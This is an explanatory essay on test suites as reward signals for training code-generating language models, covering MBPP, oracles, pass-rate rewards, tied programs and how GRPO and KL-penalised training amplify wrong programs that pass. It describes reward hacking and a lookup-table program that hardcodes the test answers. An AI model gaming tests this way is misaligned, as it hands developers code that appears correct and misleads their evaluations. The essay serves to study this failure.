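# Tests as a proxy for correctness: why different programs earn the same reward, and what that means for specifying rewards

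## How a test suite becomes a reward

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers have tested the parts of large systems separately since the 1950s, and much of today's software comes with a test suite, which is a finite list of inputs, each with the required output or a condition the output must meet. People write test suites mainly to find mistakes, but in recent years developers have also used them to train large language models (systems that learn from huge bodies of text to write prose and code). The model writes programs, the developers run the tests on each one, and they train the model towards the programs that pass. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard way of improving a model's code. The test score is a proxy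 reward, a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for the quality people want, which here is the program's correctness.

### From an intention to a score

Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) is a collection of 974 small, simple Python tasks introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). For each task, a crd worker with a basic knowledge of Python wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves the problem, and three test cases.

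One of the tasks concerns an odd property of numbers. Its author had some idea of what the function should do, and that idea is the intended behaviour: what the person who sets the task wants from the program, whether or not it ever reaches the page. What did reach the page was a task description, a single sentence asking for a function "to check if a given number is one less than twice its reverse". The number 73 qualifies, because its reverse is 37 and twice 37 is 74. Then come the tests:

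```
assert check(70) == False
assert check(23) == False
assert check(73) == True
```

Each line is an assertion, an expression that is true or false when the program runs. If it is false, Python stops with an error and the test fails. Austin and colleagues put the description and the three tests into the prompt of their largest model. The model wrote a function that turns the number into text, reverses the text, turns it back into a number and makes the comparison. The function passes all three tests.

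Someone had to decide that False is the right answer for 70. Software testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. In MBPP, the oracle was a crowd worker who wrote down three answers. In larger collections, it is often a reference solution, a program that the task's writers treat as correct and whose output on any input becomes the expected answer. This makes tests easy to produce in bulk, but any mistake in the reference solution passes into the tests. Austin and colleagues confirmed that every MBPP reference solution passes its own tests. That check catches disagreements between a solution and its tests, but not a misunderstanding they share, which is a real possibility when the same person wrote both. Barr and colleagues also define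 a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which they say nobody has access to except in trivial cases.

The intention, the description and the tests can differ from one another even in a task this small. The model's function crashes on −5 because Python can't read the reversed text "5-" as a number. Whether the crash is a fault depends on the precondition, a statement of which inputs the program must handle. The program may do anything with other inputs. If the precondition is "whole numbers from zero upwards", the function is fine. The MBPP task has no precondition, and none of its tests uses a negative number, so nothing the worker wrote determines whether the crash is a fault.

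Sometimes the tests supply what the description lacks. Another MBPP task is to find the smallest missing element in a sorted array, but the description doesn't specify where counting starts. A test with a list beginning at 1 and an expected answer of 0 shows that it starts at zero. Other descriptions stay unclear. Austin and colleagues cite the instruction to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which for a grid of two by three could mean six (the unit squares) or eight (squares of every size). They also found functions that truncated a decimal to a whole number for no stated reason, with tests that required the whole number.

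They checked part of the collection by hand and kept 426 tasks with clear wording, ordinary function signatures and tests that matched the text. On 100 tasks that exist in both forms, the model's success rate was 63% for the originals and 79% for the edited versions. Many of the model's apparent failures came from how people had written the tasks.

The last step is to run the tests and turn the outcome into a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal teaching version of this code, which saves the program and the tests in a temporary folder and runs a standard test runner for up to three seconds. The code returns 1.0 if the runner reports success and 0.0 otherwise, including after a timeout, so a correct program that needs four seconds gets the same reward as a wrong one.

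Much larger tasks go through the same steps. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects on GitHub. Its reference solutions, known as gold patches, are changes to existing software. In the training set-up in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model works inside a sealed container without internet access. It runs commands, reads the output and edits files until it submits a change. A final run of the tests then gives the whole attempt a reward of 1 or 0, however many commands it took.

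### How the score changes the model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over the programs it may write for a given description, so asking twice may produce two different programs. Training samples several programs for the same task, scores each, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the better-scored programs become more likely next time. In the simplest version, the model receives only the scores, with no account of what was wrong with the other programs.

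When a fixed check supplies the score, this method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. It applied the method to mathematics and to instruction-following tasks that a computer can check. A test suite serves as the checking function for code.

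DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the method at scale to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For competitive programming problems, the correctness part of the reward came from running the model's program against predefined test cases. Each training step scored 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions from mathematics, coding and other fields, for a total of 512 answers, and training ran for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in its experience, a model trained at large scale learns to raise the scores they give without producing better answers, a failure known as reward hacking or specification gaming.

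A score of 1 means little on its own, since nearly every program earns it on an easy task. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect. Proximal policy optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a less computationally demanding method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which calculates the baseline from the scores of a group of programs the model has just written for the same task. GRPO rates each program by subtracting the group's average score from the program's score and dividing the difference by the spread of scores in the group.

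Suppose four of sixteen programs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If fifteen pass, each scores only slightly above the average, and the single failure scores far below it. If all sixteen pass, or none does, every program scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the model becomes more like the answers "marked as correct", which for code are the programs that pass the tests, and less like the rest.

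### Every test, or a share of them

The most common score is the binary reward. For a program *p*,

R(*p*) = 1 if *p* passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, write the same rule in terms of input-output pairs. The reward is 1 if the program produces the listed output for every input. They state the rule for an "assumed ideal test suite", but the formula is the same for a poor suite, so confidence in the reward depends entirely on that assumption. They try to bring test suites closer to the ideal by training models to write tests that agree with the reference solution and still expose plausible wrong programs.

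The binary reward gives GRPO no training signal when none of the sampled programs passes every test, which can happen on a hard problem. The usual alternative is the pass-rate reward, the fraction of the suite's tests that *p* passes. In the number task above, a function that ignores its input and always answers False is right about 70 and 23 and wrong about 73, so it earns 0 under the binary reward and two thirds under the pass-rate reward.

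Li and colleagues compared the two rewards by training three models on competition-style problems with everything else held constant. The pass-rate reward gave finer scores, with 47.2% of programs scoring strictly between 0 and 1 in the groups that carried any signal, but it did not reliably produce better models. They trained one reasoning model, with seven billion parameters, using GRPO. The chance that a single program it sampled passed all tests on new problems was 40.6% after training on the binary reward and 40.9% after training on the pass-rate reward. The chance that at least one of sixteen programs passed was 57.6% with the binary reward and 55.6% with the pass-rate reward. A smaller model did worse with the pass-rate reward on both measures.

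Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A crude shortcut can pass most of a suite, while a nearly correct program with one mistake in a central step fails most of it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe a related problem in software repair, where one feature may have a single hard test and another a hundred trivial ones, many of which the software passed before the model changed it. They give more weight to tests that few of the model's current attempts pass, and report consistent gains over both plain rewards. Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, without a reliable gain, but they fixed the difficulty in advance and worked on competition problems, so the two results may not conflict. All of these experiments count a program as a success when it passes the tests on a new problem,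 so they compare ways of learning to pass tests and don't establish that the resulting programs are correct.

### When the tests misjudge a program

A program either behaves as intended or it does not, and it either passes the suite or fails it. That leaves four cases.

| | The program is right | The program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **It passes every test** | True positive: reward 1, deserved | False positive: reward 1, undeserved |
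| **It fails at least one test** | False negative: reward 0, undeserved | True negative: reward 0, deserved |

A false positive is a wrong program that passes. In the number task, a function that returns True for 73 and False for everything else passes all three assertions, but it is wrong about 1, which is also one less than twice its reverse. A false negative is an acceptable program that the suite rejects. This could happen with the MBPP functions that have the unexplained whole numbers, where a program that returned 7.5 when the test expected 7 could follow the description and still fail. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only right behaviour and complete if it accepts all right behaviour, and they note that in general no oracle is both. Even a perfect oracle would leave false positives, because a finite suite runs the program on only some of its possible inputs.

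*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two errors with two probabilities. A wrong answer receives reward 1 with probability ρ₀, and a right answer receives 0 with probability ρ₁. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one earns ρ₀. If ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, the averages are 0.9 and 0.2, so the errors narrow the gap but right answers still earn more. Anyone who knows both rates can correct for the errors by subtracting ρ₀ from the observed reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

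This is reassuring only to the extent that the errors behave like random noise, affecting every wrong answer with the same probability. Cai and colleagues, whose main experiments are in mathematics, acknowledge that real errors can depend on what the answer contains. With test suites, they depend on it almost entirely, because the same program gets the same verdict every time, apart from the occasional test that gives different results on different runs. The function that recognises only 73 passes on every run, rather than with a 20% chance, so averaging over repeated runs will not reveal that it is wrong.

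Measuring either rate for a test suite also requires knowing which programs are correct, which the suite itself cannot establish. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests, starting from candidate patches already sorted into correct and incorrect. It rewards a test based on the share of correct patches that pass it and the share of incorrect ones that fail it. The patches have to be sorted using some other check, which may have errors of its own.

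### Why tests became the usual reward for code

Tests run automatically, so a training run can score an enormous number of programs without a person reading any of them. Anyone can rerun the same suite and see the same result, which makes the verdict hard to dispute. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends running the program as the main source of reward wherever an oracle is available. For unfinished fragments of code, or for security flaws that no available test triggers, developers use weaker signals such as similarity to a reference. The survey also states that a program can meet its functional requirements and still be insecure, slow or hard to read.

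Developers use MBPP and SWE-bench both as sources of training tasks and as benchmarks for comparing models. If the training and evaluation tests share a gap, a program that exploits it raises both the reward and the published score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

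## Why different programs receive the same score

A task described as "return the last digit of an integer" needs only one line of code. Its suite has three tests: 123 must give 3, 25 must give 5 and 30 must give 0. The table shows four Python programs that pass, along with what each returns for −123, which is not tested.

| | Program | 123 | 25 | 30 | Reward | −123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
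| A | `n % 10` | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| B | `abs(n) % 10` | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | `int(math.fmod(n, 10))` | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| D | `{123: 3, 25: 5, 30: 0}.get(n, 0)` | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Program A takes the remainder after dividing by 10. Python rounds the quotient down, so −123 becomes ten times −13 with 7 left over. Program C uses a library function that rounds the quotient towards zero, so −123 becomes ten times −12 with −3 left over. Program B removes the minus sign before dividing. Program D is a lookup table that holds the answers to the three tests and returns 0 for every other number.

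All four programs earn a reward of 1. The pass-rate reward also gives each of them 1, because each passes all three tests. They are tied programs, meaning that they behave differently on some input but receive the same reward. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that nothing in the reward can separate them.

The four programs also differ on some positive numbers. For 47, program D returns 0 and the others return 7. For 9007199254740993, A and B return 3 but C returns 2, because its library function first converts the number to a floating-point format that can't represent every whole number of that size. Adding a test may therefore remove some of the wrong programs and leave others. Adding −30 would remove none of them, since all four return 0. Adding −25 would remove C and D but not A, which returns 5 because the remainder equals the last digit. Of the three original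 inputs with their signs reversed, only −123 exposes A.

Programs can also differ on the tested inputs in ways the tests don't check. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. If a test checks only the returned list, a program that sorts a copy and one that sorts the original in place and returns it will both pass, even if the test runs every line of both.

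### Counting the programs that pass

A test suite sorts programs into classes, where programs in the same class give the same output on every tested input and so receive the same score. Some members of a class differ only in how they are written. For example, `n - 10 * (n // 10)` gives the same result as `n % 10` for every integer, so it doesn't matter that no test can distinguish them. The shared score matters when programs in a class behave differently on an untested input.

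If a program may return only the digits 0 to 9, three tests have 10³ = 1,000 possible patterns of output, and the programs that produce the same pattern form one class. Exactly one pattern matches the expected answers. The binary reward gives that class 1 and the other 999 classes 0. The pass-rate reward also distinguishes among the failing classes, of which 27 are right on two tests, 243 on one and 729 on none. It still gives every program in the passing class the same score. So does any score computed only from the test results, including one that gives harder tests more weight, because those results are identical for every program in the class.

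That class is very large. Suppose the input is a whole number from −128 to 127, the range that fits in one byte. There are 256 possible inputs and ten possible outputs for each, which makes 10²⁵⁶ different input-output functions. The three tests fix three of the outputs and leave 253 free, so 10²⁵³ functions pass. (This count excludes Program C, because it can return a negative number.) Only one of these functions matches the description.

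Each test on a new input divides the number of functions that still pass by ten. After 253 tests, 1,000 functions remain, and only a suite covering all 256 inputs reduces them to one. Testing every input is easy for a byte, but for a 64-bit integer, a common size in other languages, it would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. Python's integers have no fixed maximum.

The count shows that the tests alone do not determine the program, but it treats all functions alike, and almost all of the 10²⁵³ are arbitrary lists of digits that a person or a trained model would be unlikely to write. How often a model writes a wrong program that passes depends on what the model learned in earlier training and on how well the tests catch the mistakes it tends to make.

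### When an untested input matters

When two programs earn the same score but behave differently on some input, whether either is wrong depends on what the description and any precondition require for that input.

The correct answer for −123 is 3, because the number ends in a 3, the word "integer" includes negative numbers, and nothing in the task excludes them. Program A is wrong because it returns a digit that doesn't appear in the number, and program C is wrong because it returns something that isn't a digit. Program D is also wrong. Anyone who reads the description can work out the answer, even if the person who wrote the tests never thought about negative numbers.

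For other inputs, the description leaves the answer open. MBPP task 771 asks for a function that checks whether an expression is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The empty string has no unmatched brackets, so it could count as balanced, but it arguably isn't an expression at all. The task's three or so tests don't include the empty string. A larger set of tests from the EvalPlus project does, and it takes the expected answer from the reference solution, though that answer has no basis in the description.

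Zhang found this case while auditing programs that had earned a reward from the original MBPP tests during training but failed the larger set. Task 771 had 81 such records. In 60 of them, the program failed only on the empty string, and Zhang classified these as ambiguous rather than wrong. The other 21 failed for other reasons and were still classified as wrong. An automatic count of failures would not have separated the two groups.

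The sorting example from Liang and colleagues can also have more than one acceptable answer. If a list holds several records with equal sorting keys and the requirement doesn't say which should come first, two programs may return them in different orders and both be acceptable. A test that expects the order the reference solution happens to produce makes that order a requirement, even though the task never specified it.

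A precondition can also exclude an input, and then even a crash is acceptable. The contract for MBPP task 267, a function called `square_Sum`, requires an integer argument, but three of the added tests use floating-point numbers, such as 1000000.0. Programs written for integers crash on these inputs, while the reference solution happens to accept them. Zhang examined 97 records of programs that passed the original tests for this task but failed the added ones, and attributed every failure to the tests.

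Settled, open and excluded inputs are easy to define, but a short description often doesn't show which kind an input is. Take the task "return the factorial of n", where the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, with tests for 0, 1 and 5. Three common ways of writing it all pass, and they do three different things with −1:

- A loop that starts from 1 and multiplies by each whole number up to n has nothing to multiply by, so it returns 1.
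- A recursive function that stops when n reaches 0 calls itself with −2, −3 and so on. It never reaches 0, and Python eventually halts it with an error.
- Python's library function, `math.factorial`, checks its argument and raises an error saying that the value must not be negative.

The usual definition of a factorial covers only whole numbers from zero upwards. One reader may take the word "factorial" to rule out −1 as an input, which would make all three programs acceptable. Another may conclude that the required behaviour is open because the description never mentions negative numbers. The person who set the task may have intended bad input always to produce an error, because a 1 returned without warning could pass unnoticed into a later calculation. In that case the loop would be wrong. Nothing in the description or the tests shows which reading is right, so someone would have to ask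 the person who set the task.

A program that ties with others on the tests is plainly wrong only if it mishandles an input for which the description settles the answer. If the description leaves the answer open, the program may still depart from the intended behaviour, but its writer could not have known that from the description. Adding a test for −123 corrects an omission in the suite. Testing `factorial(-1)` adds a requirement, so unless someone also changes the description, the test will fail programs whose writers followed their instructions.

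### What random testing can establish

Since nobody can test every input, a natural approach is to test a random sample and ask how likely a wrong program is to get through. Let *e* be the probability that the program errs on an input drawn by the tester's method. If the method gives every input an equal chance, *e* is simply the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *e*. If the tester draws each input independently of the others, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that *n* tests all miss the fault is

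(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a program errs on 1% of inputs, three tests miss the fault 97% of the time and 100 tests miss it 37% of the time. It takes 299 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and 459 to bring it below 1%. Rarer faults need proportionally more tests, so at an error rate of 0.1%, the 5% level takes 2,995. For a small error rate *e*, the number of tests needed to reach the 5% level is about 3/*e*.

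Zhang counts an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP. Three randomly chosen tests have a 95% chance of catching a faulty program only if it is wrong on at least about 63% of inputs. Choosing awkward inputs can make the tests much more effective than random ones, while choosing easy inputs can make them less effective.

A program with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 random tests less than 5% of the time. People often describe passing them as giving 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but this does not mean that the program has a 95% chance of being correct. Passing more random tests supports a lower upper limit on the error rate, but the limit never reaches zero while some inputs remain untested.

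The formula also assumes that the program was written without using the test inputs. Program D is wrong on about nine tenths of all integers, so it would pass three randomly drawn tests only about once in a thousand times. But it always passes this suite, because its table contains the suite's answers.

A more serious problem comes from how the tester draws the inputs. Program A is right on every positive integer but wrong on negative integers that don't end in 0 or 5, which are about 80% of the negative integers. If the tester draws positive and negative numbers equally often, *e* is about 0.4, and ten tests miss the fault only 0.6% of the time. If the tester draws only positive numbers, *e* is zero, and the chance of missing the fault is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 no matter how many tests the tester runs.

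All three tests in the original suite use positive numbers. If a test generator made new inputs by slightly changing these numbers, to 124 or 31 for example, the new inputs would very likely also be positive. Passing a thousand of these tests would look more convincing than passing three, but it would provide no evidence about how the program handles negative numbers.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) calls random testing representative when the tester draws inputs with the frequencies they have in real use. In that case, *e* is the rate at which users will get wrong answers. If users of the last-digit function never enter a negative number, its error rate in use is zero, even though it doesn't do what its description requires. The estimate stops applying when use changes, for instance when another programmer reuses the function for bank balances, some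 of which are negative.

### The classical limits of testing

Computer scientists studied these questions long before anyone used tests to train a model. Zhu and colleagues begin their survey with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Dijkstra used it to argue that testing was not an acceptable way to establish correctness. A failed test proves that a program has a fault, provided the expected answer is right, but a program can pass many tests and still fail on an untested input. Dijkstra's claim holds when there are too many inputs to try and nothing else is known about the program. If a function has only 256 possible inputs, passing a test for each one does show that it has no faults.

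Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that suitably structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the test criterion, a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough, to be both reliable and valid. As Zhu and colleagues describe these properties, a criterion is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests meeting the criterion passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some set of tests meeting the criterion can reveal that error.

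To prove this, suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one set of tests that meets it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program passes every other set that meets it too. Because the criterion is valid, at least one of those sets would expose an error if the program had one, so the program has no error.

Program A shows why a criterion must be both reliable and valid. The criterion "any three positive integers" is reliable for A because A passes every permitted set, but it isn't valid because no permitted set contains −123 or any other input that would expose the fault. The criterion "any three integers" is valid because some permitted sets contain −123, but it isn't reliable because A passes some sets and fails others. The criterion "every integer" is both reliable and valid, but nobody can carry it out.

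The theorem is sound, but Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that its practical value depends on being able to show that a particular test is reliable. They gave examples in which testing every statement, every condition or even every path through a program isn't enough. Program A is a simple case. It has one statement and one path, so a single test on 123 runs all of it, but that doesn't show the program is correct.

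Zhu and colleagues report two further problems with reliability and validity. The first, which Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980, is that the two properties are not independent, since a criterion always has at least one of them for any given program. If no permitted set of tests reveals a program's fault, the program passes them all, and the criterion is reliable because it cannot reveal the fault. The second problem is circularity. Every criterion is both reliable and valid for a correct program, so whether a criterion has these properties depends on whether the program is correct, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

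The other problem is that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements for all programs, as William Howden showed in 1976. The last-digit task shows why. For any computer program M, we can write a function that takes an integer *n*, runs M for as many steps as the size of *n*, and checks whether M has finished. If M is still running, the function returns the correct last digit. Otherwise it returns −1, which is never correct. This function always gives an answer, and it is free of faults exactly when M runs for ever.

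Suppose an automatic method could produce, for every program, a finite set of tests certain to expose a fault if there is one. Applying it to this function and running the tests would reveal whether M ever finishes. But no algorithm can decide this for every program, a result from the 1930s known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the method can't exist.

A sufficient set of tests exists whether or not M finishes, but no general method can find it. If M finishes at step 5,000, the single test *n* = 5,000 exposes the fault, and if M never finishes, there is no fault to expose. The argument requires inputs without a size limit and a language in which people can write any program, so it does not apply to the function with 256 inputs or to a small enough family of programs.

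### Fewer alternatives, fewer tests

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin took up the question of smaller families in 1982 by separating two ideas of what it means for tests to demonstrate correctness. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, set them out as definitions. Let P be the program under test, T the set of test inputs and P_C a correct program. T is *reliable* for P if

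P(x) = P_C(x) for every x in T implies that P and P_C are the same function.

This definition applies "reliable" to a set of tests, in a stronger sense than Goodenough and Gerhart do when they apply it to a criterion. It also refers to a correct program, which the tester may not have. The other definition uses a set of alternative programs instead. T is *adequate* for P, relative to that set, if every alternative that agrees with P on T computes the same function as P. If at least one alternative is correct, an adequate T is also reliable, because if P gives the right answers on T, it agrees there with the correct alternative and so must compute the same function.

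The number of tests needed depends on which other programs someone might have written. If the alternatives to program B are only A, C and D, the single input −123 is adequate, because each of the four programs returns a different value. The three original tests are not adequate, because all four programs agree on them. If the alternatives are all 10²⁵⁶ functions on a byte, at least 256 tests are needed, even though the task and the correct answer are the same.

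Some infinite families of functions also need very few tests. Two points determine a straight line, and *n* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most *n*. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, extended the idea to programs that share a fixed pattern of recursion, and showed that one finite set of tests can distinguish any two different functions in such a class.

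*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) considers LISP programs that can only take lists apart and join the pieces together, with no conditions, loops or unnecessary steps. If two such programs agree on one input whose items are all different, and both are defined on that input, they agree on every input, because the output shows where the program took each item from. For example, a program that turns (a b) into (b a) must have swapped the items, but the input (a a) would not show whether the items had been swapped. One well-chosen test is therefore enough, but only for someone who knows that the program belongs to this class. A lookup table such as program D does not belong to it, because it has to check which input it has received.

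Guarantees of this kind can fail when one of their assumptions is false. Budd and colleagues also studied decision tables, which list the actions to take for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. They proved that, under certain assumptions, tests that expose every change to a single "don't care" entry will also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. They showed that this assumption can't simply be dropped by building two tables with four conditions each. The tables agree on eight inputs that expose every such change to the first table, but they differ on another input.

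Restricting the alternatives doesn't guarantee that the tests can be computed either. Budd and colleagues proved that if a method can automatically generate tests separating a program P from every inequivalent program in a set, then one can also decide whether P is equivalent to any given member of that set, by running both on the tests and seeing whether they agree. Equivalence is undecidable for most programming languages of interest, so the alternatives have to come from a set whose structure makes it decidable.

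They proposed assuming that a competent programmer wrote the program, so that either it or a program close to it is correct. The tests then need to rule out only the programs close to it, which is the basis of mutation testing. The assumption is reasonable when the programmer understood the task and made a small mistake. Program A fits it well because it is one call to `abs` away from a correct program. Program D doesn't fit, and there is no reason to expect the assumption to hold when the writer aimed only to pass the tests.

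Bergadano and Gunetti turned adequacy into a procedure. It starts with no tests. A learning program looks for an alternative to P that agrees with P on all the tests so far. The procedure then searches for an input on which the two differ, adds it to the tests and repeats. The tests are adequate when the learner can find no alternative that behaves differently from P. If P is program B and the learner first proposes A, the input −1 separates them, since A returns 9 and B returns 1. It also excludes C and D, which return −1 and 0, so the procedure stops with one test.

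They proved that the procedure works for a finite set of alternatives whenever equivalence is decidable within that set. Since it often isn't, their implementation searches for a limited time for an input that separates P from an alternative. If it finds none, it gives up, so it may discard an alternative that differs from P. The tester still has to check that P's outputs are right, because an adequate test set shows only how P differs from the alternatives.

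They chose a learning program because testing is closely connected to learning from examples. A learner sees some inputs and outputs and has to work out which program produced them. A test set is adequate when only one program in the set of alternatives fits its inputs and outputs. The three last-digit tests therefore have the same weakness whether they are used as tests or as training examples. Someone who saw only those three pairs of numbers could not work out whether they came from A, B, C or D.

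According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers responded to Howden's result by giving up the search for ideal criteria in favour of practical approximations, such as the percentage of statements or branches that the tests run. These are easy to measure and help a tester find code that no test has reached. In their 1997 survey, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of software that meets it was still unclear.

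## What training and selection do with tied programs

A test suite gives tied programs the same reward, but a model trained on that reward doesn't end up writing them all equally often. Their relative frequencies depend mainly on how often the model wrote each one before training, but also on the update rule, chance in the sampling and any small extra term in the reward. None of these is necessarily related to correctness.

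### Equal rewards become equal advantages

GRPO's rating of a program against its group is called the program's advantage. For program *i*, with reward Rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task. Three are right and pass, two are wrong and pass, and three fail. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484.

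| Programs | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, passing | 1 | +0.77 | +2.32 |
| 2 wrong, passing | 1 | +0.77 | +1.55 |
| 3 failing | 0 | −1.29 | −3.87 |

The formula uses only rewards, so every passing program gets an advantage of +0.77, and two fifths of the total positive advantage goes to wrong code. If all five passing programs were wrong, the advantages would be the same, and all of the positive advantage would go to wrong code.

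The effect is stronger when passes are rare. If one wrong program passes and the other seven fail, the passing program gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a passing program most strongly on hard tasks, where few programs pass. How often that program is wrong depends on the model and the test suite.

Switching to a similar algorithm doesn't help, because any rule that computes advantages from rewards alone gives tied programs the same advantage. Li and colleagues also trained models with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward. In the group above, each passing program would get 1 − 4/7, or +0.43, whether or not it is correct.

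### What a penalty for change preserves

Many training runs include a charge for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) gives the objective for rewards of 0 and 1. Written out as sums over all programs *y*, it is

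Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing program *y*, p(y) is the new probability, and β sets the size of the charge. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that maximises it. The derivation adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, then sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

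R(y) − β( log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every program. Taking exponentials,

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ).

Dividing this expression for program *a* by the one for program *b* gives

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β ).

If the two programs are tied, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, so their ratio stays exactly where it was.

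A model might start with a 0.10 chance of writing a correct program, a 0.30 chance of writing a wrong one that passes the tests, and a 0.60 chance of writing one that fails. With β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies the first two probabilities by exp(5), about 148, and then rescales all three to sum to one.

| | Right | Wrong but passing | Failing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
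| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 100% |

Training raises the share of correct programs the model writes from 10% to 25%, entirely by reducing how often its programs fail the tests. The pass rate rises from 40% to 99%, so someone watching it could easily conclude that the task was almost solved. Weakening the penalty further can't raise correctness above 25%, because only a quarter of the starting model's passing programs were correct.

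The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so a program that the starting model never writes stays at zero. *SAGE* (2026) makes the general point that the KL-penalised objective sharpens what the starting model already does and suppresses what it rarely does. If a right program starts at a probability of one in a million and a wrong program that also passes the tests starts at 0.30, the right one is still 300,000 times less likely at the optimum.

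### Training without the penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out, as Li and colleagues and Zhang did in their experiments. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without it, the variety of a model's outputs keeps falling during training, and that a penalty preserves some of that variety but lowers training accuracy. A simple model shows how variety can fall even among programs with equal rewards.

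Suppose the policy has one adjustable number z(y) for each complete program and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z). Let J = Σ p(y) R(y) be the mean reward, which under the binary reward is the pass rate. Raising z(y) slightly changes J at the rate

p(y) (R(y) − J).

Plain gradient ascent moves each z(y) at this rate. Since log(p(a)/p(b)) equals z(a) − z(b), it changes at the rate p(a)(R(a) − J) − p(b)(R(b) − J). When both programs pass, both rewards are 1 and the rate becomes

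(p(a) − p(b)) (1 − J).

The rate is positive if *a* is more likely than *b*. As long as some programs still fail, the more likely program's lead grows, although both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the general form of this equation and describes the process as a "rich-get-richer feedback loop".

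We can follow the starting model above through this process by treating its right, wrong and failing shares as three single programs. The sum of the three z's stays constant during training, and so does the difference between exp(−z) for the right program and exp(−z) for the wrong one. Together, these two quantities determine the shares at any pass rate. The last column gives the right share if the ratio between the tied programs stays at its starting value.

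| Pass rate | Right, plain gradient | Wrong but passing, plain gradient | Right, ratio preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 22.5% |
| 99% | 4% | 95% | 25% |

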